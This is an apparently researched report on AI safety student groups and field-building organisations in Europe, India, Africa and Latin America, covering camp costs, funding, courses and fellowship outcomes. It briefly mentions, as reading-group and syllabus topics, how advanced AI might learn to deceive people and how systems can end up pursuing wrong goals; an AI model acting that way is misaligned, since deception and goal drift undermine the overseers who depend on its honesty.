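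An ML4Good camp now costs about €30,000, or €1,500 a participant, and staff pay is the largest item. At the time of the interview, ML4Good was running 12 camps a year with 20 places each, or about 240 participants a year, with two full-time employees and a changing group of contractors. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* records a grant of $140,382, which would pay for about four camps at this price. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme has also funded some camps, so organisers in Europe have at least one public alternative to the few private donors most student groups depend on.

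The camps have also moved away from students. Oliveira said that the board expected advanced AI soon and wanted people who could contribute at once, and that people with work experience were easier to place in jobs. One *Experience Report* is by an Indian project manager living in Germany who had no background in machine learning and attended a governance camp in Lyon. ML4Good (2026) scheduled four eight-day camps for September and October 2026, one in Britain and three in France. Two were technical and two covered governance and strategy. All were free apart from travel. The organisers look for people who have already taken a first step, such as taking a course or attending a local university group's events. The first camp led to a student group in Lausanne, and the camps now rely partly on student groups for applicants.

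Participants who write about the camps tend to recommend them, but those who gained little are less likely to write. A commenter on *My experience at ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp* left the 2025 French camp with a step-by-step plan for contributing, which they had lacked before. Another participant, in an *Experience Report* on the British camp of March 2024, found the schedule slightly too intense and the later sessions of each day often less productive. ML4Good names alumni at the UK's AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and the research training programme MATS, but the list doesn't show what share of participants found such work.

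Other organisers copied the format quickly. EffiSciences helped with the Lausanne camp and a German one in 2023. By late 2024 there had been more than ten camps, including several in Britain and one in Brazil, and Singapore had one in September 2025. A bootcamp is easier to copy than a club because it needs a venue and a trained teacher for about a week, and doesn't need a successor when the founder graduates. However, it doesn't give participants weekly meetings afterwards, as a club can.

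### What ENAIS does for small groups

Lone organisers in cities such as Bergen or Trieste have nobody nearby to ask for a speaker, a facilitator or advice. Researchers and field-builders from several countries founded the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) because these organisers rarely heard of one another. They launched it with an online meeting on 5 April 2023. Volunteers ran it at first, starting with a map and a database where people could look for collaborators in their own city.

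ENAIS also offered to help researchers find funding and an employer of record, a company that formally employs someone on another organisation's behalf. Without one, a researcher in a country with no AI safety organisation may have a grant but no simple way to receive a salary. The founders chose to work across Europe partly because people can travel freely within the Schengen area and partly because EU laws affect all member states at once.

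ENAIS's best-known programme is AI Safety Collab, which coordinates courses for many local groups. It also sends a newsletter to field-builders, publicises retreats and conferences, and has developed a more advanced policy course called Deep Dive. A group of five people can therefore offer its members further courses and events without organising them itself.

ENAIS has also tried to start national and city organisations, advertising for founding directors in the Netherlands, France and Brussels. *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director* listed nine local groups for the new body to support, including Tilburg, Nijmegen and Maastricht. *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* described a role of 20 to 40 hours a week, recruiting and training people for work on EU policy. The AISafety.com directory now lists a Dutch network that collaborates with ENAIS but nothing in Brussels,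 which is surprising given how much AI regulation comes from there.

The ENAIS network is short of money and staff. In October 2025 it was looking for a part-time executive director to set its strategy and raise funds. It then told local organisers that it couldn't pay facilitators in the winter 2026 round of AI Safety Collab. Relying on ENAIS protects small groups if they lose their own organiser, but leaves them exposed if the network loses its funding.

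### How the American model changes in Europe

American organisers can aim at a short list of universities because many of the strongest students compete for places there. Universities in Germany and the Netherlands are ranked closer together, although particular departments stand out. A founder in Groningen or Tübingen may therefore have about as many promising students as one in a more famous city, but no single group can reach most of the country's best students. In France, by contrast, a few selective schools take many of the strongest students, and CeSIA says the MVA master's programme gets most of the country's talent in AI.

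Many European students, especially in Italy and Spain, live with their parents and commute, so an evening discussion with a free dinner suits them less well than students who live on campus. EffiSciences found that meeting online was a poor substitute, at least for project groups without a mentor. A week-long residential camp avoids the commute, though students with jobs may not be able to attend.

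Teaching in English opens a course to students across the continent, which is why ML4Good uses it in all its camps. But it also excludes students who would follow a difficult argument better in their own language. EffiSciences gave its one-day introductions in French and put the recordings online. Translation can also cause confusion, because the usual French word for "safety" is *sécurité*, and "security" becomes *sûreté*. An English speaker may therefore mistake a French AI safety group for a cybersecurity group. Dutch universities offer many degrees in English, so groups there can use the standard syllabus more easily.

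Clubs are also less central to student life in some European countries than on American campuses. In Paris, EffiSciences relied more on courses and contacts with professors, while Groningen's organisers found established student associations to work with. In France, AI ethics already had academic approval but AI safety mostly did not, so Dana and colleagues wanted to meet ethics researchers and work on problems both fields share. The Groningen group also considered discrimination and misinformation alongside catastrophic risks, arguing that their causes and remedies often overlap.

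European groups can offer students a route into work on EU regulation that American groups can't easily match. CeSIA contributed to the code of practice that spells out what the EU's AI Act requires of companies developing general-purpose models. A law student in Groningen can write a thesis on a proposed directive and later work for the people who apply it. EU institutions generally hire citizens of member states, so American and British graduates are usually ineligible. This is a practical reason to recruit in Europe, even for someone who cares only about how much each recruit contributes.

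### Do "top university" rules favour British and American students?

When CEA announced its focus universities, nearly all of them American or British, one reader objected that the choice created a national bias. The objection concerned effective altruism groups but applies equally to AI safety groups. To get into Oxford, French and German students have to think of studying abroad, apply in a second language, often pay more and, since Brexit, get a visa. A programme that recruits only at such universities therefore sets a higher bar for them than for equally able British students.

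The reader also thought that world rankings undervalued universities outside English-speaking countries, but largely withdrew this claim after another reader pointed out that rankings based on research data also put American and British universities on top. The point about access doesn't depend on the claim, since Oxford may well be better than any German university while most of Germany's best students still never apply there.

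Invented numbers can show how many recruits this might lose. Suppose Britain and France each have 1,000 exceptionally able students, and that 400 of the British but only 20 of the French attend a focus university. If groups there recruit a tenth of the able students on campus, they gain 40 people from Britain and two from France. Suppose also that 400 of the French students attend a handful of selective schools in Paris. Groups at those schools would gain another 40 people if they recruited at the same rate. The bias here comes from a list that omits the Paris schools, and a funder can correct it by adding them while still concentrating on a small number of institutions.

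Germany may have no right list of universities to focus on, because its able students may be spread too evenly. If 1,000 of them were spread evenly over 20 universities, each would have 50. If a group recruited five of those 50, gaining 40 people would take eight groups, each needing a founder and a successor. Another reader of CEA's announcement saw this as a possible reason to give student outreach in such countries a lower priority, but noted that Germany seemed to have a great many effective altruists for its population. The even spread may therefore be less of an obstacle than this arithmetic suggests.

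The European record partly supports the objection. Dutch students built lasting groups without focus universities, and ML4Good turns away most of its applicants, so a short list of American and British campuses would have missed some of the interest in AI safety. But some of those applicants are professionals, and some may have studied at Oxford or Cambridge. ML4Good could settle part of the question by publishing where its applicants studied and which of them later found work in the field. A funder who wants to reach Germany's scattered students could pay for a few camps open to applicants from every campus, then support any clubs that attendees start when they return home.

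## Student groups in India

India resembles France more than Germany in that a few institutions take many of its strongest engineering students. The best known are the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), where a funder focusing on India's top universities would probably start. An AI safety course was due to start at IIT Delhi in 2023, but the Indian student groups in AISafety.com's directory are all at other institutions.

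### IIT Delhi

The AI Safety Careers Fellowship of August 2023 was free and open to every IIT Delhi student, from undergraduates to doctoral students. The organisers said in *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (AISCF IIT Delhi, 2023) that applicants needed no background in machine learning or AI safety. They planned three discussion groups of eight to ten people: one for students with research experience in machine learning, one for those who knew the basics, and one for beginners. Separate groups let beginners ask simple questions without holding up experienced students, but they take three times as much of the facilitators' time as a single group. The 24 to 30 places were about as many as UBC's group in Vancouver offered on its first course. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online AI safety courses, hosted the announcement and advised the organisers.

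The seven-week syllabus was adapted from BlueDot's. It started with artificial general intelligence, then spent two weeks on how an AI system could end up with the wrong goal. Its designers might reward something slightly different from what they want (reward misspecification), or the system might learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere (goal misgeneralisation). Students would also read about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money or influence. The next two weeks covered scalable oversight, which is supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The sixth week covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The last week covered careers and either AI governance or agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems.

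The organisers expected participants to read three to four hours a week, compared with about two and a half in the common model. They promised printed copies of the readings a week ahead and breaks for exams. AISCF IIT Delhi (2023) also advertised online guest lectures by researchers from universities such as Berkeley and Stanford, a cheap way for students in Delhi to meet people who work in the field. There is no public record of how many students finished the course or what they did next.

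IIT Delhi students could also go to weekly reading meetups. In *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #2*, Basil Labib planned 45 minutes of silent reading, then 45 minutes of discussion on questions that participants chose by vote. Nobody has to prepare, and Georgia Tech's organisers are considering the same arrangement. Labib offered a choice of three research papers and gave priority to students with machine learning experience. The listing shows four attendees. According to Labib's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #3*, eight people went to the next meetup to discuss a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on how advanced AI might learn to deceive people.

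It isn't clear whether the fellowship's participants came to the meetups, because Labib doesn't mention the fellowship in the invitations. The invitations are undated, but one of the papers came out in July 2023, so the meetups took place around the time of the fellowship or later. Groups of four and eight people are small for a large institute, but reading groups at UBC and Georgia Tech were about the same size.

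It is unclear whether students at IIT Delhi are still meeting. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a copy of the AISafety.com directory from the volunteers who maintain it, lists no student group at IIT Delhi or any other IIT. A first-year student who looked there for a group to join would conclude that there wasn't one, but the directory misses some groups.

### Other campuses and cities

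The two Indian universities in the directory are BITS Pilani, a selective private university in Rajasthan, and the National Institute of Technology (NIT) Agartala, a public engineering institute in the far north-east. The directory has no entry for IIIT Hyderabad, a leading computing institute, or for any ordinary state university.

NIT Agartala has the better-documented history. Aditya Raj founded its effective altruism group and later AI Safety India, a national organisation. In AI Safety India's funding application, *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, his team says he ran two introductory courses on effective altruism with 20 participants each, and a book club that kept 10 to 15 active members for three years. These activities weren't specifically about AI safety, and the figures come from a team seeking funding. Still, the book club ran for longer than any activity at IIT Delhi is known to have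 lasted, and Agartala is far from India's main technology centres. Raj's record suggests that a persistent organiser matters at least as much as a prestigious university.

Students can also work on AI safety without a club. *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, by Basotia and Kashyap J, describes databases of the risks of using AI in Indian education and lending, which two students built with three professors as advisers. The students also wrote a test of whether language models are biased by caste, religion or language. Some of its questions give enough information to answer, and others are ambiguous. In tests of this kind, a model shows prejudice if it answers an ambiguous question by guessing from someone's caste instead of saying that it doesn't know.

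City groups mostly serve people who have already graduated. In *SAGA*, Acharya invites researchers, company founders, investors and policy specialists in the state of Gujarat to a group in Ahmedabad that started in about June 2026. Bangalore also has reading groups. Students may be welcome at these meetings and could meet future employers, but city groups don't recruit at the start of term or schedule around exams. Aditya Arpitha Prasad has worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to coordinate AI alignment field-building across India. A national organiser like him could introduce isolated students to one another, but each campus would still need someone to arrange meetings.

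### AI Safety India's online course

Raj next offered a course to students worldwide, which AI Safety India announced in *Fundamentals of Safe AI (Phase 1 Program)* (2025). The free online programme was due to run for ten weeks, from June to mid-August 2025. Participants would study in groups of five to ten for eight weeks, then spend two weeks on a project. The course would take 6 to 10 hours a week, and more during the project. Applicants needed no knowledge of AI safety, though some familiarity with the programming language Python would help with the project (AI Safety India, 2025).

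The team hoped for more than 100 participants, which would require 10 to 20 groups. It had agreed to partner with NIT Agartala and Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj University, a private university near Mumbai, and planned in-person meetups at NIT Agartala and IIT Madras where possible. After the course, promising participants would go on to a research fellowship in India and then write papers for publication.

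The team asked for money on Manifund and raised nothing. Its minimum budget was $6,710, with everyone working unpaid. Paying facilitators and staff would have raised the total to $34,210, or about $340 for each of 100 participants, roughly a fifth of what an ML4Good camp costs. Most of the minimum budget was for software, including two video-call services and a $2,000 transcription tool, and a volunteer course could do without much of it.

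AI Safety India has published no attendance or completion figures, so it is unclear how many people took the course or whether it went ahead as planned. The team had warned in its application that it was already overloaded. An unpaid course with 10 to 20 groups also needs many facilitators who have free evenings for ten weeks. The directory lists the organisation as active. Raj has since become a fellow at SPAR, which gives him a route into research.

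### Impact Academy's fellowships

Impact Academy, which runs fellowships for people who want careers in AI safety, offered Indian students a broad course and a selective fellowship in the summer of 2024. It offered both through Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative it incubated. Axiom Futures' *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students and young professionals to an online course of eight to ten weeks. Axiom wanted people from economics, law and public policy as well as science and engineering. It aimed the course mainly at Indians at home and abroad, but encouraged applications from other countries, especially poorer ones.

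The selective programme was a two-month, full-time research fellowship in Bangalore, open to advanced students and people already in work. Axiom Futures provided a stipend, housing, an office and a week in London. Each fellow worked on a technical project with a mentor from an AI safety laboratory or research institution. A student far from an AI safety hub could therefore meet foreign researchers on one short visit and do the rest of the work in India, without giving up a summer's income.

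Taufeeque, one of Axiom's research managers, graduated from IIT Bombay in 2022, a year before the IIT Delhi fellowship was due to start. He also worked for FAR AI, an American AI safety organisation. If graduates like him tend to find the field without a student group, some members of a new IIT group would have done so anyway, and judging the group by its members' later careers will overstate its effect.

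Impact Academy then opened a larger programme to people from any country. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024) announced funded placements of three to six months at organisations including FAR AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Fellows who did well could hope for a permanent job with their hosts. Impact Academy would pay $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. At that price, a student club that knew its members well would have been a cheap source of applicants.

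Neither Impact Academy nor Axiom has published how many fellows took part, how many were students, or how many stayed in the field. Without those figures, it is impossible to tell whether a few expensive fellowship places helped Indian students more than spending the same money on small grants to campus groups would have. Outcomes from the Bangalore fellowship would be especially useful because they would show whether students can enter the field while training mostly in India.

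### Jobs and visas

Visas make foreign placements uncertain. Impact Academy expected its fellows to work in person at their host organisation if they could get a visa, and offered those facing delays a desk in one of its shared offices at AI safety hubs. This helps only if the office is in a country the fellow can already enter. A student with a job offer from an Indian company may be reluctant to turn it down for a placement that depends on a visa.

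There are also few places to work on AI safety in India. Pandey and Jain (2026), in *AI Safety for Builders*, call the country's AI safety community small for its population and technical talent, and say that Indian technology workers are strongly focused on building products. *Inspiring India’s Middle‑Schoolers to pursue AI Safety, Governance, and X‑Risk Work*, another funding proposal, similarly argues that culture, the school curriculum and the glamour of the work steer teenagers towards building AI rather than making it safe. Both proposals sought funding to fill this gap, which was a reason to stress it, and neither measures how many students would choose safety work if the jobs existed.

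Pandey and Jain want to make use of the interest in building things. They have $10,000 for a free, part-time online fellowship in which 20 to 25 people will work in small teams for four weeks to make safety tools, tests or datasets. The fellowship takes 8 to 12 hours a week and requires no visa, so participants can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. Half the money is for computing and software. The organisers expect some teams not to finish and worry that others will present a good prototype that nobody uses afterwards.

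A building project could attract students to a campus group in India who would never sign up for a reading course. But organisers would have to choose the projects carefully. Renan Araujo's worry that newcomers would drift into making AI more powerful is serious in India, where so many of them already want to build AI products. A tool that finds unsafe answers in Hindi contributes to safety, but a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't, even if students learn just as much from making it.

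### The AI Impact Summit

New Delhi hosted a global AI summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* noted beforehand that AI safety, the only subject of the first two summits in the series, had become one of many. In the Carnegie India podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute the idea that India left safety behind. Balaraman Ravindran, of IIT Madras, co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. Even if they are right about the summit's agenda, student groups needed more specific help, such as money, supervisors or a way to find one another.

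Most of the preparatory events were for people already working in the field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) helped organise a closed meeting of experts in New Delhi that November. In December, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras held an official conclave in Chennai. IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) invited technology leaders, policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and anyone else interested, so a student could have registered for the panels. The two roundtables, of about 20 people each, were closed. Careers360 reported that the organisers expected the discussions to inform the working group's contribution to the summit.

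Organisers of AI safety groups used the summit to find one another. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, an online meeting on 4 February, listed 107 people as going, and its programme included talks on lessons from organising in India. The event was for professionals, researchers and organisers, so someone running a student group could have asked to join. Pandey also helped run an informal AI safety mixer during the summit, which drew 30 to 40 people. Either event could have put a lone student organiser in touch with a mentor or speaker, though there is no record of a student group starting as a result.

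Academic interest may help students more than the summit itself. The conclave's main topics included a shared collection of datasets, tests and tools for AI safety, with a focus on poorer countries. Students could contribute work such as Basotia and Kashyap J's test for caste bias. The government's IndiaAI Mission is also funding safety projects at universities. According to Tech Observer, researchers at IIT Kharagpur are to build a detector for faked voices, and IIIT Dharwad is working with a company on a tool for finding security weaknesses in generative AI. These projects mainly address harms AI already causes, so a student worried about losing control of advanced AI might have to persuade a professor to widen the subject. IIT Madras already has the kind of centre that Georgia Tech's organisers had to campaign for. A student who started a group there could ask the centre's staff for a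 speaker or a project supervisor in the first term.

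## Student groups in Africa

African students are more likely to come across AI safety through a national or city organisation than through a club at their own university. AISafety.com's directory lists only three African campus groups, all in Nigeria. In South Africa and East Africa, the people who run introductory courses recruit across a whole country or region.

### South Africa's national organisation

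The University of Cape Town's effective altruism student society, Effective Altruism UCT, took up AI safety early. It started in 2018, according to the *Retrospective for Inaugural EA SA Summit 2024*. In September 2021 it held an online panel whose speakers included a member of OpenAI's policy staff. The panel was to discuss catastrophic risk first, and then whether rich countries' control of powerful AI would increase the exploitation of Africa. In 2023 the society organised *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* at IndabaX, a machine learning conference, with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

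Some of the people involved stayed in Cape Town and helped build AI Safety South Africa, the national organisation that Leo Hyams founded and runs. Benjamin Sturgeon, who spoke at the workshop, is now its strategic director. Claude Formanek, who helped moderate the panel, became a research manager there.

Hyams and Sturgeon ran their pilot course under the name AI Safety Cape Town. Hyams reports in *Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course* that 76 people completed it with the help of 18 volunteer facilitators. He asked donors for $3,960, or $220 per volunteer, and raised nothing. By June 2025 AI Safety South Africa was offering 12-week courses on alignment and governance online and in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. Most of the country's best-known universities are in or near those cities, so a student could join a discussion group in person even if her campus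 had no club.

Attendance between courses is much lower. Five people went to one of the organisation's reading groups in Cape Town, and 15 went to its year-end *Community Update & Lightning Talks* in 2025. Hyams says he has helped at least ten people move their careers towards AI safety, including one who became a fellow at MATS. He doesn't say how many of the ten were students, or how many had already planned to do so.

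### The Cape Town fellowship

From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with people and one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund the fellowship, reports in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) that the programme accepted ten fellows, about 1% of applicants. Their mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, and research managers in Cape Town gave them day-to-day advice.

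Two fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built a tool to explore whether AI agents can draw out people's views and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents can identify when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu worked on the theory of agents that cooperate because they can detect how similar they are. Partway through the programme, the organisation held a research workshop at Stellenbosch University with its Policy Innovation Lab. More than 80 guests came to the closing event at UCT.

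The fellowship shows that an organisation in Cape Town can attract strong applicants and well-known mentors, but it did less to train Africans than its name might suggest. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Since six of those countries are outside Africa, at most four fellows came from the continent. The organisers had wanted an international cohort, partly to make Cape Town a hub that researchers elsewhere would know and visit. They had promised that at least 30% of the fellows, or three people, would be South African.

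The fellowship was also expensive, at about $20,500 a fellow, 46% of it for stipends, according to the organisers' appeal on Manifund. One place cost five times the total pay of the pilot course's 18 facilitators. A course is meant to find interested people, while a fellowship is meant to give a few of them research experience and contacts. But a fellowship that takes one applicant in a hundred leaves most local course graduates without a next step.

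### The African Hub at UCT

The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. Jonathan Shock, interim director of UCT's AI Initiative, said the hub was needed because existential risk is important, but researchers have paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and the effects of AI on African workers (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*).

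The two partners had already worked together on a white paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), which found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had an AI safety institute. The paper calls for one, along with safety tests in at least 25 African languages. Until governments create such institutes, African graduates who want to work on AI safety at home will mostly have to look to universities and nonprofits.

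The hub could offer students more than most campus clubs do, if its plans work out. The UCT AI Initiative lists two planned courses for honours students, who in South Africa are in the year after a first degree. One would cover AI safety, peace and security in Africa, and the other would cover technical AI safety. It also lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, and quarterly hackathons. In *Impact & Outcomes*, the hub sets targets of at least six publications and training for more than 20 researchers.

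These are still plans, and EffiSciences' accredited courses in France brought few students into the field. The hub's honours students would at least have access to a supervisor and a research place, which many of the French students lacked. The hub's students may choose to study disinformation or labour markets and never work on the loss of human control over AI. But UCT is a partner in the cooperative AI fellowship, so a student who wanted to work on advanced systems would know whom to ask.

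### ILINA in Kenya

The ILINA Program, founded by the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu, recruits from across Africa and gives a small number of people much more training than a campus course would. In 2024 it invited undergraduates and recent graduates to a seminar of about ten weeks, followed by a three-month fellowship. The program covered animal welfare and biological risks as well as AI.

By 2026 it was offering separate governance and technical tracks. According to the listing for its *Junior Research Fellowship*, governance applicants should have a background in social science or the humanities, and technical applicants a background in programming. Fellows were to attend weekly seminars from April to June, then spend at least 20 hours a week on a research project from August to November. Most of the work is remote, so someone at a university with no interested professor can get a mentor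 and several months of supervised research, but has to fit the work around a degree or a job.

ILINA's research topics are closer to mainstream AI safety than the UCT hub's. *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited projects on using existing legal standards to prevent catastrophe, stopping AI-assisted biological attacks, and persuading governments in poorer countries to take existential risk more seriously. For the next round, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes work that turns test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for their governments. A law graduate in Nairobi could bring local knowledge to this work that a researcher in Oxford would lack.

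Abungu publishes regularly. Besides the 2023 paper on countries that look like bystanders, he co-wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) and an article on African safety capacity for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The fellows' record is harder to judge. In a funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the programme says it has helped Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but it doesn't say how many, or what share of applicants it accepts. One backer said he was betting on the founder, whose work he knew. That is a reasonable way to make a small grant, but it does little to help an unknown organiser in Kampala.

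### Two national organisations in Nigeria

Nigeria has two national organisations with similar names. AI Safety Hub Nigeria, founded in 2025, wants to set up student-led hubs at universities. It advertises "6+ University Hubs" in *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety*, but this is best treated as a target, because the same document describes starting with four to six institutions in the first year and the organisation is still seeking money for them. It would train the student leaders, give them a curriculum and connect them to programmes abroad, much as Kairos does for its groups.

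Its main offering, the AI Safety Pathways Exploration Programme (APEx), is free, online and open to Nigerian students of any subject. *Your pathway into AI Safety starts here* describes three weeks of study, with an optional fourth, at four or five hours a week. Students would first learn about the main branches of AI safety and what is at stake in Nigeria, then about the day-to-day work in each branch. In the third week they would assess specific fellowships and jobs and write a plan with three concrete next steps. In the fourth they could present the plan for criticism, and the strongest would get mentors and referrals.

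APEx is closer to careers advice than to the usual introductory fellowship. In 12 to 20 hours, a law student can discover the field of AI governance and find out whether she likes it, but most participants would need a longer course to prepare for MATS or the other competitive programmes to which the organisers hope to refer people. The organisers promise to tell students when other work would suit them better. They planned a pilot for the second or third quarter of 2026 and have a waiting list, but their website gives no participant numbers.

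The other organisation, AI Safety Nigeria, reports more activity. In its appeal, *Learn & Launch*, it says it held the country's first AI safety summit, with the head of the government's information technology agency as the main speaker. In December 2025 it began monthly training sessions without outside money. It also reported starting reading groups at two universities in the previous two months. These are the closest thing to campus clubs that any of the national organisations describe. It doesn't name the universities or say how many students came.

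### The missing 1.4 billion

In his essay *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, Oladimeji, who takes part in AI Safety Nigeria's work from Ibadan, argues that AI safety should include Africans. One of his arguments concerns the values models learn, since companies train them on mostly Western text and pay mostly Western people to rate their answers. Oladimeji builds mental health tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and finds that what models have learned about distress and proper behaviour is often wrong for West Africa.

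He also argues that weak regulators make it easier for people to gradually lose oversight of AI through surveillance and disinformation. He has sat in international meetings on AI rules where African delegates had little technical support. That lack of support is the easiest problem to act on, since a well-trained graduate could be useful to a delegation within a year or two. The argument about values is less directly connected to catastrophe. A model that misreads distress in Yoruba can do harm, but correcting it would not show whether a much more capable system would stay under human control.

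The figure in the essay's title is Africa's whole population, so it measures how many people the decisions affect, not how many could work in the field. A reader answered Oladimeji with a list of existing African work: ILINA, the UCT hub, the African agenda paper and CASA, a new centre run by the researcher Sumaya Nur Adan. Oladimeji knew of ILINA and the hub but had left them out of his essay, and he hadn't heard of Adan's centre. Since he leads AI safety work in Nigeria and still didn't know about it, a second-year student in Accra is probably unaware of several such organisations.

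Another exchange was about Leicht's advice to put national interests first. Oladimeji largely agreed, but said Leicht was thinking of countries like Canada, whose institutions can act on such advice, while Nigeria first has to gain a place in the discussions. He didn't think Nigeria had to choose between serving its national interest and reducing global risk, because an official who understands how human oversight fails can protect Nigerians and also contribute to a treaty.

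### East Africa, Ghana and Zambia

AI Safety East Africa has the clearest figures of the volunteer organisations. Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* reports more than 150 applications for the group's courses in 2025. The organisers accepted 40 people in four cohorts, and 22 (55%) finished. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts had about the same completion rate, although AI Safety East Africa had no outside money and Georgia Tech's group had years of experience. Several participants started promising projects, but the volunteers lacked the time and money to help complete them.

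Some of the learners came from Uganda, but the directory lists no student group there or in Ghana. Someone starting a group in Ghana could look for academic support at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology, since four of its researchers helped write the African agenda paper. Other efforts are very new or small. *Building AI safety capacity in Zambia through community* describes AI Safety Zambia's first public meetup, which drew students, teachers and software developers in Lusaka in June 2026. Encode Africa runs online events for young researchers, and 14 people registered for its *AI Safety Action Weeks May Edition*. Seven registered for *AI Safety & Security Reading*, an online series from an effective altruism group in Somalia.

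### Why organisers work across campuses

The East African course helps explain why there are so few clubs. Its 40 learners came from seven countries, an average of fewer than six each. That is enough for one discussion group per country, but the members might all attend different universities. An online course can bring them together immediately, while a campus club needs enough of them at the same university.

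Facilitators are scarce too. AI Safety East Africa turned most applicants away because it had too few volunteers, and those it had were in Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan. If each volunteer had started a club at home, students in Rwanda or Ethiopia would have had no one to teach them. Pooling facilitators made sense, though a few universities might already have had enough interested students to fill a small course of their own.

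Organisers in Cape Town also seem to have stayed after graduating. South Africa had hardly any of the AI safety jobs that draw American organisers away, which may have given Sturgeon and Formanek more reason to help build an organisation at home. Students in several cities depend on that one organisation for staff and money, as small European groups depend on ENAIS.

AI Safety Hub Nigeria plans to combine a shared national course with a trained student on each campus who recruits members and arranges meetings. The course alone can't replace a club's recruiting at the start of term or its regular meetings afterwards. The plan's success will depend largely on finding these student organizers and paying their costs.

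### Computing, travel and money

Oladimeji acknowledged that training a leading AI model from scratch costs far more than African research groups can afford, but few student projects need nearly that much computing power. The Cape Town fellowship budgeted 2% of its costs for computing, or about $410 a fellow. This understates its needs, since the cloud company Lambda also donated computing time. Reading groups need almost no computing power. The shortage matters most to students who have finished a course and want to run their own experiments without access to a laboratory's computing account.

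Travel keeps more people away. The organisers of a 2024 effective altruism summit in Cape Town accepted 14 people with travel support and 103 without. Eleven of the 14 came, but only 23 of the 103. Money may not explain the whole difference, because the organisers did not choose at random whom to support and sent acceptances late. But of the 80 people without support who stayed away, 61 had asked for it. Some of those who got support still struggled because they had to pay first and claim the money back. AI Safety Nigeria's budget includes bus fares for undergraduates, a cost that hardly arises when members live on campus.

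Visas are another reason to hold programmes in Africa. The Cape Town organisers hoped to attract researchers who would have trouble entering Britain or the United States. But according to the listing for the *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, applicants from outside South Africa would need visitor visas, which the organisers would not sponsor. A bootcamp in Nigeria would be simpler for a student in Lagos, and AI Safety Hub Nigeria hopes to persuade ML4Good and others to hold bootcamps there.

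Fellows also need enough money to live on. ILINA's 2026 scholarship was $5,000, or about $14 an hour for the project work and less if seminar time is included. The programme wants to pay $12,000, which is closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere offer, but its fundraising appeal was $79,950 short of its goal. Fellows in Cape Town received $3,000 a month plus housing. A graduate supporting her family might be able to accept the Cape Town offer but not ILINA's.

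Almost all the known outside money comes from Europe and North America, and it has gone mainly to South Africa.

| Organisation or programme | Known outside support |
|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | $117,000 from Open Philanthropy; $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | $100,000 pledged by the Cooperative AI Foundation; $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
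| UCT's African hub | British and Canadian government development funds |
| AI Safety East Africa, 2025 | None |
| AI Safety Nigeria, 2025 | Little or none |

The government money makes UCT's hub less dependent on the private donors who support most AI safety groups, though aid budgets can shrink too. The volunteer organisations have no comparable funding. AI Safety East Africa's founders paid for everything themselves in 2025 and said they couldn't continue. They asked for as little as $500 to keep going, less than 3% of the cost of one Cape Town fellow, and had no pledges a month before their appeal closed. AI Safety Nigeria asked for $2,500 and also had no pledges four weeks before its deadline.

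Donors may doubt that groups this small will last, and the volunteers have little evidence that they will. For a few thousand dollars, a funder could find out by paying AI Safety East Africa's facilitators for one more round, helping the most committed graduates start groups at their own universities, and checking which of those groups were still meeting a year later.

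## Student groups in Latin America

Latin American organisers have had more outside money than most in Africa, but the region's two best-known programmes for students, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The largest community still running, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), depends on volunteers.

### Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship

Condor Camp, which Renan Araujo co-founded, ran three residential camps for talented Brazilian university students. The students attended career workshops and lectures on alignment and governance, did exercises with the speakers, and planned projects. Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, records a $652,465 grant in *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024*, in addition to earlier support in June 2023.

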